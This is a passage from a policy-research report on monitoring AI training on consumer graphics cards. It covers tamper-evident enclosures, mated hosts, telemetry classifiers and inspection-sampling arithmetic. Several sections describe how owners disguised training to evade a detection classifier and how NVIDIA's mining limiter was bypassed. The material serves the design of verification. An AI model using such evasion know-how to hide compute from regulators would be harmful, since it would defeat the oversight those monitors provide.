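A physically unclonable function, or PUF, could remove the need for the battery. It derives a secret key from tiny physical variations, such as the electrical properties of a wire mesh in the enclosure wall. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh and destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne doubt that losing the key would by itself stop a sophisticated owner from using the accelerator. The accelerator would have to depend on the key, for example to decrypt its firmware, and one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could make every device usable without its key.

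That objection matters less for logging. If the host signed its log with the PUF's key, opening the case would leave the host unable to sign, and an inspector could notice this remotely. The card might still work, but the owner could no longer produce valid logs for it.

False alarms are another reason to prefer tamper evidence to tamper response where evidence is sufficient. A damaged seal leads to an inspection, while a mistaken tamper response could destroy a card that sold for $1,999 at launch. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year (an assumed rate), an owner of 2,100 cards would lose about two a year, and a country with a million monitored cards would lose a thousand. Home computers get knocked, moved and posted to repair shops, so their false alarm rate could easily be higher than a data centre's.

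### Prototypes and lead times

Searches found no published test of a complete flexHEG device. Researchers have built or tested parts of one, including the power-measuring prototype mentioned earlier.

Radio sensing has a longer record. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a transmitter and receiver inside a computer's case that measure how radio waves travel through it and trigger an alarm if the measurement changes greatly. This could protect an enclosure that needs openings for air, but moving fans also disturb the waves. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) addresses such disturbances by adding a surface that changes how it reflects the waves, and reports that this can make detection more sensitive and robust. Petrie and Aarne caution that the radio prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes.

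Work on how the hardware should respond to tampering is at an earlier stage. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented research on destroying a GPU when a sensor detects tampering, using products anyone can buy. The speakers call their approach immediately deployable, but deciding reliably when to destroy a chip is harder than destroying it. TamperSec, a company that makes secure enclosures for AI hardware, claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to chips. The claim comes from a job advertisement, posted by jonathan h, for an engineer to design and prototype tamper-detection parts.

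Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1–3 years. New chips with stronger security would take 2–5 years, including the time to replace most older chips.

They warn that their report's feasibility estimates rest on "very optimistic assumptions", including political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of the estimates. They rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible and tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible, meaning that tamper-proof chips still need some technical innovation.

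Other estimates are similar. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for data centres could be ready in 1–3 years, and a full flexHEG system in 2–4 years if it proves easy to fit to current hardware. They estimate development would cost $10 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry would then turn into a product.

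All these estimates are for data-centre accelerators. Consumer cards would probably take longer, because companies such as Asus and MSI sell the same GPU on many boards with different coolers, and an enclosure that fits one may not fit another. New chips would also spread more slowly than in data centres, because gamers have less reason to replace a card that still works.

### Locked processors, phones and consoles

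Manufacturers have bound parts together for years, usually to block tampered components or pirated games. Their experience suggests that this works reasonably well but causes trouble when something breaks or changes owners.

AMD's server processors have a feature called Platform Secure Boot. If a server vendor such as Dell turns it on, the processor permanently records the vendor's signing key and from then on starts only with firmware signed by that vendor. This makes it harder for an attacker to run altered firmware, but a second-hand processor may not start in another vendor's server, so buyers have to find out where it came from. The processor is locked to a vendor, not to a single board, so an owner whose board fails can replace it with another from the same vendor.

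Apple paired the iPhone's fingerprint sensor more tightly, using a key shared with the phone's security processor to prevent someone from swapping in a false sensor. In 2016, a software update disabled iPhones whose sensors had been replaced by independent repairers, leaving them showing only "Error 53". Apple apologised and issued another update that revived the phones, but without fingerprint recognition. In later models, unofficial replacement screens and batteries could trigger warnings or lose features. Apple began to relax its rules on used genuine parts in 2024.

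Microsoft paired the Xbox 360's disc drive with its main board, so a new drive couldn't play games unless a repairer transferred the old drive's electronics or key. People still played pirated discs by altering the original drive's firmware, because the pairing confirmed which drive was in the console but not what firmware it was running. A mated host has the same problem if it can recognise its card but can't verify the card's firmware.

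Sony uses a milder arrangement for the removable disc drive of newer PlayStation 5s. The owner can fit a drive at home but has to register it over the internet. A similar procedure might suit the retrofit: if a host failed, an inspector could record the end of its log, check the card and authorise a new host. The pairing would then be permanent only in that the owner couldn't change it alone. That seems enough for monitoring, and it would avoid scrapping many working cards.

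### A mated host in a gaming PC

Heat would be the first difficulty, since nearly all of an RTX 5090's 575 watts would have to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well, or around both, where it must let air or liquid through. For air cooling, they suggest a metal foam that blocks any direct line of sight into the case. In a home the foam would collect dust, and the owner couldn't open the case to clean the fans or replace the thermal paste.

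If the host is the PC's main processor, the owner can't replace the processor or the motherboard without breaking the bond. A separate host avoids this, but some RTX 5090s already take up the space of three or four slots, so the card and the host might need a sealed box outside the PC. A Thunderbolt 5 cable to such a box carries about 8 gigabytes of PCIe data a second, an eighth of the slot's speed. This would slow some games, but it would barely slow a small training run, because the run's data mostly stay on the card.

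With a permanent bond, a failure in either part also makes the other useless. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 per cent of cards and 2 per cent of hosts fail each year. After five years, 14 per cent of cards would have failed on their own, and another 8 per cent would still work but be unusable because their host had failed. That 8 per cent would fall close to zero if an inspector could authorise a replacement host.

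None of the sources gives a price for a consumer retrofit. A rough engineering estimate is $500 to $1,300 a card, made up as follows:

- $300 to $700 for a small computer with 32 gigabytes of protected memory and a full-speed connection to the card
- $100 to $300 for the enclosure and sensors
- $100 to $300 for fitting and checking

NVIDIA's current form of confidential computing requires a server processor, which would cost more. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level support. Twenty per cent of the price of a $1,999 card is about $400, which is below the low end of the estimated range. Few gamers would voluntarily pay that much for a device that doesn't benefit them.

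A shared enclosure looks more practical for an owner with many cards in one place. Petrie and Aarne note that a larger enclosure is probably quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each accelerator. An animation studio could seal eight cards and their hosts in one cabinet with a shared cooling system, and the cabinet could hold mass-produced graphics cards of different shapes. However, anyone who got into the cabinet could reach all eight cards. Each cabinet would also need repairs more often. At the assumed 3 per cent failure rate, it has a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one card each year, so the studio would need either sealed-in spares or an inspector present whenever a technician opened the door.

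## Could the card monitor itself, and would it recognise training?

A mated host puts a second computer beside every card, which accounts for most of its cost and inconvenience. A graphics card already contains small processors that run its firmware, and sensors for power, temperature and activity, so perhaps it could keep the record without a host. NVIDIA could write new firmware for existing cards, software could read their existing counters, or designers could build a meter into future chips. With any of these options, a government would also need a way to distinguish AI training from other uses of gaming cards.

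### Firmware, counters or a new meter

New firmware would come closest to Shavit's main design, in which the chip keeps its own log. Firmware on the card could pause the work immediately and read the memory directly, whereas a host depends on the card to do either. Shavit notes that firmware could also hash the memory quickly if it can use the chip's own processing power. But NVIDIA would have to write and sign this firmware, and owners would have to install it. As far as NVIDIA's documents show, an RTX 5090 couldn't prove that it was running the new version.

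Counters avoid the installation problem. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and measures its power use and the traffic on its links. With some extra logic, it could also enforce a maximum set by a licence. Gaming cards offer a simpler set of readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), standard software for monitoring a GPU. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that these readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation (2016), and that collecting them doesn't slow the card.

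Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed them for debugging. Monfared and colleagues warn that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

The table compares the three routes. The judgements about consumer cards are engineering inferences.

| Route | Could it reach cards already sold? | What could it record? | Main weakness |
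|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware | Yes, if NVIDIA signs it and owners install it | Memory snapshots and activity | The card can't prove which firmware it is running |
| Existing counters | Yes, on NVIDIA cards since 2016 | Activity, power, temperature and memory use | Whoever controls the host can falsify them |
| Purpose-built meter | No | Number of operations, perhaps with a limit | No working prototype |

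### Building a meter into the chip

Besides adapted counters, Ansari describes two designs for metering hardware. One is flexHEG. Its single enclosure is easier to protect than many scattered parts, but everything then depends on the guarantee processor inside. It is also unclear how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through that processor.

The other design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip begins to malfunction. To renew the allowance, the block generates a nonce and waits for a new licence signed by the authority. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer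 fixed in the chip.

Each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attacks takes a lot of extra circuitry. With many blocks, the system doesn't depend on any single one, but they are all exposed on the chip's surface with no enclosure.

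Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari adopts Aarne and colleagues' estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, metering would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Consumer cards, which owners replace less often, would probably take longer.

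The ratings come from Ansari's reading of published work, not from a panel of experts, and Ansari didn't independently check the transistor counts or development times. Chip companies may also have made unpublished progress. Even so, a meter in future chips can't help with the cards that the retrofit is meant for, so monitoring those cards without a mated host requires firmware or existing counters.

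### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already used software to detect and restrict one kind of work on gaming cards, which Shavit cites as a precedent for his logging firmware. In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce, and gamers were competing for them with people who wanted to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. At the time, Ethereum's network paid miners whose computers won a guessing contest much like the parallel puzzle described earlier. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second.

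*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced NVIDIA's response on 18 February, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. The new card's driver would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. NVIDIA said it wanted to get more cards to gamers. It also launched a separate line of mining processors without display outputs, which miners could pack more closely together. The limit therefore helped to divide one market into two, which gave NVIDIA a commercial reason to enforce it.

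PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that NVIDIA said the limiter used a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS, the firmware that starts the card. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* adds that NVIDIA relied on signature checks for both the BIOS and the driver.

The first failure was NVIDIA's own mistake. In March, within five weeks of the launch, it released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations, then withdrew the driver. NVIDIA later restored the limit on newly made RTX 3060s by requiring more recent drivers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* guesses that NVIDIA did this by blowing fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware. Cards already sold would have kept their fuses intact.

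From late May 2021, NVIDIA also limited newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, and its partners labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change didn't apply to cards people had already bought. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that NVIDIA had taken the same position in February.

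Developers of mining software soon found ways around the limit and eventually unlocked the cards completely, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter*. The limit officially lasted about 20 months, but it was fully effective for much less time than that.

NVIDIA removed its mining limiter because it no longer had a purpose. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that no other cryptocurrency was profitable enough to attract many GPU miners. Four weeks later, the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti found that a new driver had doubled the card's usual hash rate. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) says the driver's release notes didn't mention the change, and suggests that NVIDIA wanted to clear its stock of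 older cards. The new Linux driver also left the limiter switched off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*.

This is mixed evidence for monitoring by the card itself. NVIDIA showed that it could add a mining detector to millions of gaming cards within months, but only to new cards and for a single, well-known algorithm. Training is much more varied. Developers had good reason to build and share a bypass for the mining detector because many miners could profit from it. Far fewer people want to hide a large training run, though some might have a government's resources.

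One inference from this history is that a mated host could also control which drivers a card uses. NVIDIA could remove the limit with an ordinary driver update because the driver helped to enforce it. The driver runs on the host, so a Verifier could approve each version and have the host refuse all others. This would keep faulty drivers off monitored cards as long as somebody tested each version properly first, and it would prevent NVIDIA from ending the monitoring without the Verifier's agreement.

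### Why counting operations isn't enough

Suppose a future RTX 5090 had a meter that counted every operation. If the card trained for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, the meter would show about 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations, the figure used earlier to estimate the size of a cluster. The card can also do about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations a second of the 32-bit arithmetic common in graphics. An animator who rendered films at half that speed for 90 days would use about 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the total for training.

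Counting only tensor-core activity would separate some of these cases. But gaming cards also use AI to upscale images, so tensor-core activity doesn't necessarily mean the card is training a model.

This problem exists in data centres too. Shavit writes that there is "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip is training a neural network, and should therefore log its weights, or is doing exempt work such as climate modelling. He suggests that the compilers for other kinds of program could sign their output, or that every chip could save occasional copies of its memory and code for inspectors to classify later. Until somebody finds a reliable method, he would exempt some chips from logging. The Verifier could then vouch only for the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored, and would press the owner to include more over time.

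Exemptions make sense for a data centre in which most chips do AI work, but not for consumer cards, which mostly run games, video and small models. Taking snapshots on every card instead would be wasteful. At the 1.2 terabytes per card per year estimated earlier, the owners of ten million cards would have to store 12 million terabytes a year, most of it the contents of games. If a host could recognise when its card was probably training a model, it could take snapshots only then.

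### Recognising training from nine readings

Researchers can often distinguish training from other work without looking at the program or its data. Ansari cites classifiers that used records from a computing cluster at MIT to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari rates the technique as ready for use where the machine's operator cooperates, but notes that nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training.

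Rahman and Tajdari carried out such a test. Once a second, their software recorded nine NVML readings:

- how busy the processor was
- how busy the memory was
- how much memory was in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the processor's clock speed
- the memory's clock speed
- data sent over PCIe
- data received over PCIe

None of these readings contains any part of the model or the training data. Training and inference can still produce different patterns in them, because training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update.

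The study covered 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Six were data-centre accelerators and three were consumer GPUs: the RTX 4050 Laptop, the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 in which the researchers tried to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle cards. The list doesn't mention games, which is a serious omission for monitoring gaming cards, although that wasn't the study's purpose. The runs were short, averaging about five minutes of GPU time each.

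The software divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, the change in memory use and any regular rhythm. It passed these to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. The version intended for deployment first separates AI work from other work, then separates training from inference. For the second step, it ignores absolute levels of power and memory and uses only patterns over time, so that it doesn't simply learn how much power a particular GPU uses.

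Those patterns matter because a single snapshot of the chip's activity can make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training configurations did for each byte they moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

Across all nine GPU models, the classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Windows of only five seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

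Consumer cards produced less consistent results, as the accuracy figures in this table show.

| GPU | Classifier trained and tested on this GPU | Classifier trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | 95.1% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.9% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Six data-centre GPUs | 99.4–100% | 99.8–100% |

A classifier trained on just one GPU model often did poorly on another. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent between data-centre GPUs, but it was lower between consumer cards, and often below 50 per cent when a classifier trained on a consumer card was tested on a data-centre GPU. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this doesn't matter for governance, because a regulator can collect examples from many models, and the results in the last column support this. But they tested only three consumer cards, all from NVIDIA, which is a small sample of a market that also includes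 AMD and Intel.

Other classifiers use more detailed information. Rahman and Tajdari compare theirs with WAVE, a 2026 system that identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 measurements of each GPU program. The profiling tool that collects them makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which few owners would accept on a gaming card. In earlier work, Gangwal and colleagues used similar measurements to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. They predicted that miners might be able to evade detection, but only by earning less.

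### When the owner disguises the training

The 98.2 per cent figure overstates how well the classifier would do against an owner who had invented a new disguise. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, each time designing disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and then training a better classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed some families completely, but after training on examples of a disguise, it detected every case.

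To estimate how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left out one family of disguises at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one. Detection averaged 92.2 per cent across the 20 families but was below 90 per cent for five of them. It was lowest, between 43 and 87 per cent, for disguises designed by an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings.

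Rahman and Tajdari call that last situation a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It would be more plausible in a consumer retrofit if every mated host contained a copy of the classifier, because owners would then have millions of copies. It would be safer for the host to store the readings and the Verifier to run the classifier elsewhere. Nine readings a second, at four bytes each, come to about 1.1 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store.

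Keeping the readings would also let the Verifier check old records again after learning to recognise a new disguise. An owner would have to choose a disguise without knowing which classifiers the Verifier might use later. Both suggestions are inferences from the results, and Rahman and Tajdari tested neither. The stored readings would also show when each person had used their computer, which is a significant drawback in a home.

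They argue that physics makes training easier to detect. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. Nobody can train the model without using this extra energy. This is true, but the readings don't show how much text the card has processed. A card that trains slowly can draw the same power as one that runs a model quickly, so the classifier still depends on other patterns.

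Training spread across several GPUs was easier to detect. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised multi-GPU training, even when it hadn't seen the particular disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between the GPUs. That is encouraging for data centres, but their largest test used eight GPUs in one server. They didn't test training over the internet with DiLoCo or a similar method, in which the GPUs communicate much less often. A consumer card in such a run might look more like a card training alone, where disguises worked best.

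### Protecting the readings

All these results depend on the readings being true. Rahman and Tajdari list, but didn't build, three protections that a real system would need: a way to read the counters without the owner interfering, signed messages that the owner can't forge or replay, and proof that the approved monitoring software is running.

A mated host could supply the last two with the attestation and signing described earlier. It would also help with the counters, because the danger that Monfared and colleagues describe comes from whoever has full control of the host, and the owner of a sealed, mated host wouldn't have that control. The host would still have to rely on the card's firmware to report accurately, because a gaming card gives it no way to check the reports.

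The host could rely less on the card's own reports by taking some measurements itself. If it sits on the card's only data connection, it can measure the PCIe traffic directly. Its driver allocates the card's memory, so it can also track how much is in use, and a sealed enclosure could contain a separate power meter and thermometer. That would cover five of the nine readings, but the card would still have to report its two clock speeds and how busy its processor and memory were. Nobody has tested whether five readings are enough, though Kimpson's measurements of supply current suggest that power alone carries useful information.

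Rahman and Tajdari provide some evidence that an outside meter would work. They plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 into an inexpensive smart plug and compared its readings with the power that the card reported. For ordinary work, the best fit was

$$P_{\text{wall}} \approx 0.97\, P_{\text{card}} + 76 \text{ watts}$$

For each additional 100 watts the card reported, the plug measured about 97 more. Individual readings typically differed from the fitted line by 38 watts, partly because the plug measured the whole computer. A meter on the card's own power supply should be more accurate. It could expose a card that reported little activity while drawing several hundred watts, but it couldn't establish what the card was doing.

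### What the error rates would mean for ten million cards

Even if the readings are honest, a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when very few cards are doing what the Verifier is looking for. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a country monitors ten million cards and 1,000 of them are taking part in large training runs. With 98.9 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier would flag about 989 of those 1,000 cards and about 306,000 of the others.

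The chance that a flagged card is really in a large run is

$$\frac{r b}{r b + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.989 \times 0.0001}{0.989 \times 0.0001 + 0.0306 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0032$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $b$ is the share of cards in large runs. Only about one flagged card in 310 would be a correct identification. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The Verifier could make the classifier more cautious, since its output is a probability and not just a yes or no, but it would then miss more training.

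The false-positive rate for gamers might also be quite different from the study's 3.06 per cent. About two thirds of the non-training runs in the study were AI inference, which is probably harder to distinguish from training than a game is. If most of the false alarms came from inference, the rate for gamers would be lower. If popular games resemble training, it could be higher. Somebody would have to test the classifier on a wide range of games to find out.

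The example also assumes that the Verifier judges each card on one 30-second reading, but a sensible inspector would take several. If errors were independent and the Verifier flagged only cards that looked like training in all of three readings, false alarms would fall from 306,000 to about 290, and the Verifier would still flag 967 of the 1,000 training cards. If it required five out of five, there would probably be no false alarms, and it would still flag about 946 training cards.

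However, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a game that resembles training one day will probably resemble it the next. If one card in a hundred regularly ran software that the classifier always mistook for training, 100,000 owners would stay on the list however often the Verifier checked. More frequent checks could make the problem worse if a single positive reading were enough to raise an alarm. Consecutive 30-second windows give 2,880 readings a day, so with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, a card that did no training would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

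Duration is more useful, because a large training run occupies its cards for most of the day over weeks or months, while somebody who plays games for four hours a day uses the card for 17 per cent of the time. A rule that flagged only cards that appeared to be training for more than half of a week would not flag this person, even if the classifier mistook all of their play for training. It would flag an animation studio or a small company that runs a chatbot all day if the classifier regularly mistook their work for training. It would also miss training that took up less than half the week. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted only minutes, so their study provides no direct evidence of how well a week-long rule would work.

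Some people would also be training models legitimately. The classifier can detect that a card is training, but not whether it is part of a 10²⁴ FLOP run or a student's weekend project. If one owner in a hundred trained small models, the Verifier would have another 100,000 correctly classified cards to consider.

The classifier therefore seems most useful for deciding where to look more closely. Shavit suggests developing less exact checks that need fewer resources and can prompt more demanding ones, and the classifier would fit this idea well. After several days of apparent training, a mated host could begin taking snapshots. The owner would only then have to keep copies of the memory and, if an inspector asked, provide a training transcript. A gamer whose game was misclassified would have little to do beyond showing which program had been running.

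Evidence from groups of cards could narrow the search further. Suppose that 50,000 of the ten million cards are in places with at least 100 cards each, and that these include all 1,000 in large runs. If the Verifier checked only those places, a single reading would produce about 1,500 false alarms and 989 correct flags, so about two in five flags would be correct. The pattern within each place would also help. If a hall of 1,000 cards were all training together, about 989 would be flagged at once, compared with about 31 flagged through random errors if they were doing other work. The number of false alarms could be much higher, though, if every card ran the same program and it was mistaken for training.

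A swarm of cards in people's homes has no shared building for the Verifier to check. The Verifier would have to find another connection between the cards, such as updates that many of them exchange at the same times. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test whether their readings could reveal such a connection.

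## How many cards would have to be found, fitted and inspected?

Shavit suggests retrofitting consumer chips, but only if someone can detect them first. Well over 100 million graphics cards are probably in use. By his sampling formula, hundreds of inspectors could catch a very large training run by examining only a tiny share of these cards each year. But the formula works only if the Verifier has already registered and fitted almost every card, which looks far harder than inspecting the sample.

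### Many cards, many owners

Manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop graphics cards in the year to June 2026, a total calculated from quarterly counts by Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm. The firm counted 12.0 million cards in the third quarter of 2025 (Jon Peddie Research, 2025) and 11.5 million in the fourth (*Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*). In the second quarter of 2026 it counted 12.5 million, 10 per cent more than in the first (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). These counts include cheap cards as well as RTX 5090s, but exclude the GPUs inside laptops.

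The firm's forecasts for the number of cards in use are less steady. In December 2025 it forecast 152 million by the end of 2029. In its next report it forecast 172 million, and in its latest it forecasts 193 million by the end of 2030. That last figure is about four years of sales at the present rate. For the calculations, 100 million is a reasonable round figure, since it leaves out many of the oldest and slowest cards.

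Nobody seems to have published the consumer share of the world's AI-capable computing power, so the figure here is a rough guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, which excludes gaming GPUs, according to Epoch AI's methodology. If 10 million of the 100 million consumer cards are about as fast as an RTX 5090 (2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) and the rest are a quarter as fast, together they would equal about 6.6 million H100s, or 30 per cent of the combined total.

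The share is probably lower by now. Epoch AI's NVIDIA data ran to October 2025, and it estimates that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued for another year, the consumer share would now be about 12 per cent. This consumer computing power is also only theoretical, because most of it is in separate homes.

Data-centre accelerators are much easier to trace to their owners. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. It lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners of NVIDIA computing power. Even OpenAI and Anthropic use chips owned almost entirely by their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A Verifier who reached agreements with a handful of companies could therefore inspect a large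 part of the world's AI chips, whereas gaming cards probably have tens of millions of owners.

Those owners also sell their cards, and Shavit's directory of owners would have to record each sale. If each of 100 million cards were sold once every four years (an assumed rate), the directory would need 25 million updates a year, many of them after private cash sales. Shavit would exempt the few individuals who buy data-centre chips, so long as they own only a small fraction of the total, but the same exemption would cover most of the market for gaming cards.

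Cards also get lost, which can hide deliberate diversion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state could let some of its chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data centre. The excuse is plausible only if some chips do go missing by accident. A government could try to keep losses of data-centre chips low enough for any large one to stand out. But if owners of gaming cards lost or threw away 1 per cent of them a year without reporting it, a million cards would disappear annually, and the 21,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be hard to notice among them.

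### The sampling formula

Shavit's formula gives the number of cards the Verifier has to inspect at regular intervals to find at least one that took part in a forbidden training run and logged a snapshot of it. Let $q$ be the chance that one random inspection finds such a card:

$$q = \left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\frac{H}{aTC}$$

The number of cards to inspect in each interval is then

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

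where

- $s$ is the number of cards inspected in each monitoring period
- $T_m$ is the length of that period in days
- $T$ is the length of the training run in days
- $C$ is the total number of cards
- $a$ is the number of FLOPs one card can do in a day
- $H$ is the size of the training run in FLOPs
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots each card logs a day
- $p$ is the chance of detection that the Verifier wants.

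Suppose, for example, that there are 100 million cards, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1.73 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a day. The Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 30 days, and inspects cards every 30 days. Each card logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so $f$ is 0.1.

At full speed, the run needs $H/(aT)$ cards, which is about 19,300, or one in every 5,200. About 95 per cent of those cards will have logged at least one snapshot, so $q$, the share of all cards with a snapshot from the run, is roughly 1 in 5,500. If the Verifier inspects $s$ cards, the chance of missing the run every time is $(1-q)^s$, which falls to 10 per cent after about 12,600 inspections. Repeating these inspections every 30 days means about 153,000 a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a tenth as many cards, so the Verifier would have to make about 1.5 million inspections a year.

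The factor $T_m/T$ matters when a run lasts longer than one monitoring period. The owner can then use fewer cards, but the Verifier gets several chances to sample them. Shavit calculates that even if the owner made the run 100 times longer, the chance of detection would fall by less than 5 per cent. Spreading the work over extra cards for a shorter time doesn't help the owner either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and there are more cards whose inspection could reveal the run.

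### Why 100 million cards need fewer inspections than 10 million

In a similar example for data-centre chips, Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and calculates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. That is more than the 153,000 for gaming cards, even though there are ten times as many of them.

The reason is that faster chips can do the same run in smaller numbers, which makes the run harder to find. When the run uses only a small share of the cards, $q$ is tiny and $\ln(1-q)$ is very close to $-q$, so the formula simplifies to

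$$\text{inspections per year} \approx \frac{365\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)}{1-e^{-fT_m}} \cdot \frac{aC}{H}$$

The length of the run cancels out, and the number of cards affects the number of inspections only through $aC$, the speed of the whole fleet. Shavit's 10 million chips have a combined speed of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, and the 100 million gaming cards have 2 × 10²², so his fleet needs 1.5 times as many inspections.

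| Fleet | Number of chips | Speed of each (FLOP/s) | Run to catch (FLOP) | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gaming cards | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ | 153,000 |
| All gaming cards | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |
| Shavit's data-centre chips | 10 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | About 10²⁵ | 232,000 |
| Gaming cards in clusters | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,500 |
| Gaming cards in clusters | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ | 15,300 |

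The example overstates the fleet's speed by assuming that every gaming card is as fast as an RTX 5090. With the earlier mixture of 10 million fast cards and 90 million slower ones, the fleet would be about a third as fast, and 50,000 inspections a year would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Verifier would have to inspect each fast card four times as often as a slow one, because a run needs fewer fast cards.

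Shavit also assumes that chips train at full speed, which no real run achieves. At 30 per cent utilisation a run needs more than three times as many cards, so fewer inspections would catch it. But a snapshot from the first $H$ FLOPs of a run doesn't incriminate the owner, who could have stopped there. The formula's 90 per cent chance of detection therefore applies only to runs that reach $2H$. To have that chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Verifier has to set $H$ at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which doubles the number of inspections to about 306,000.

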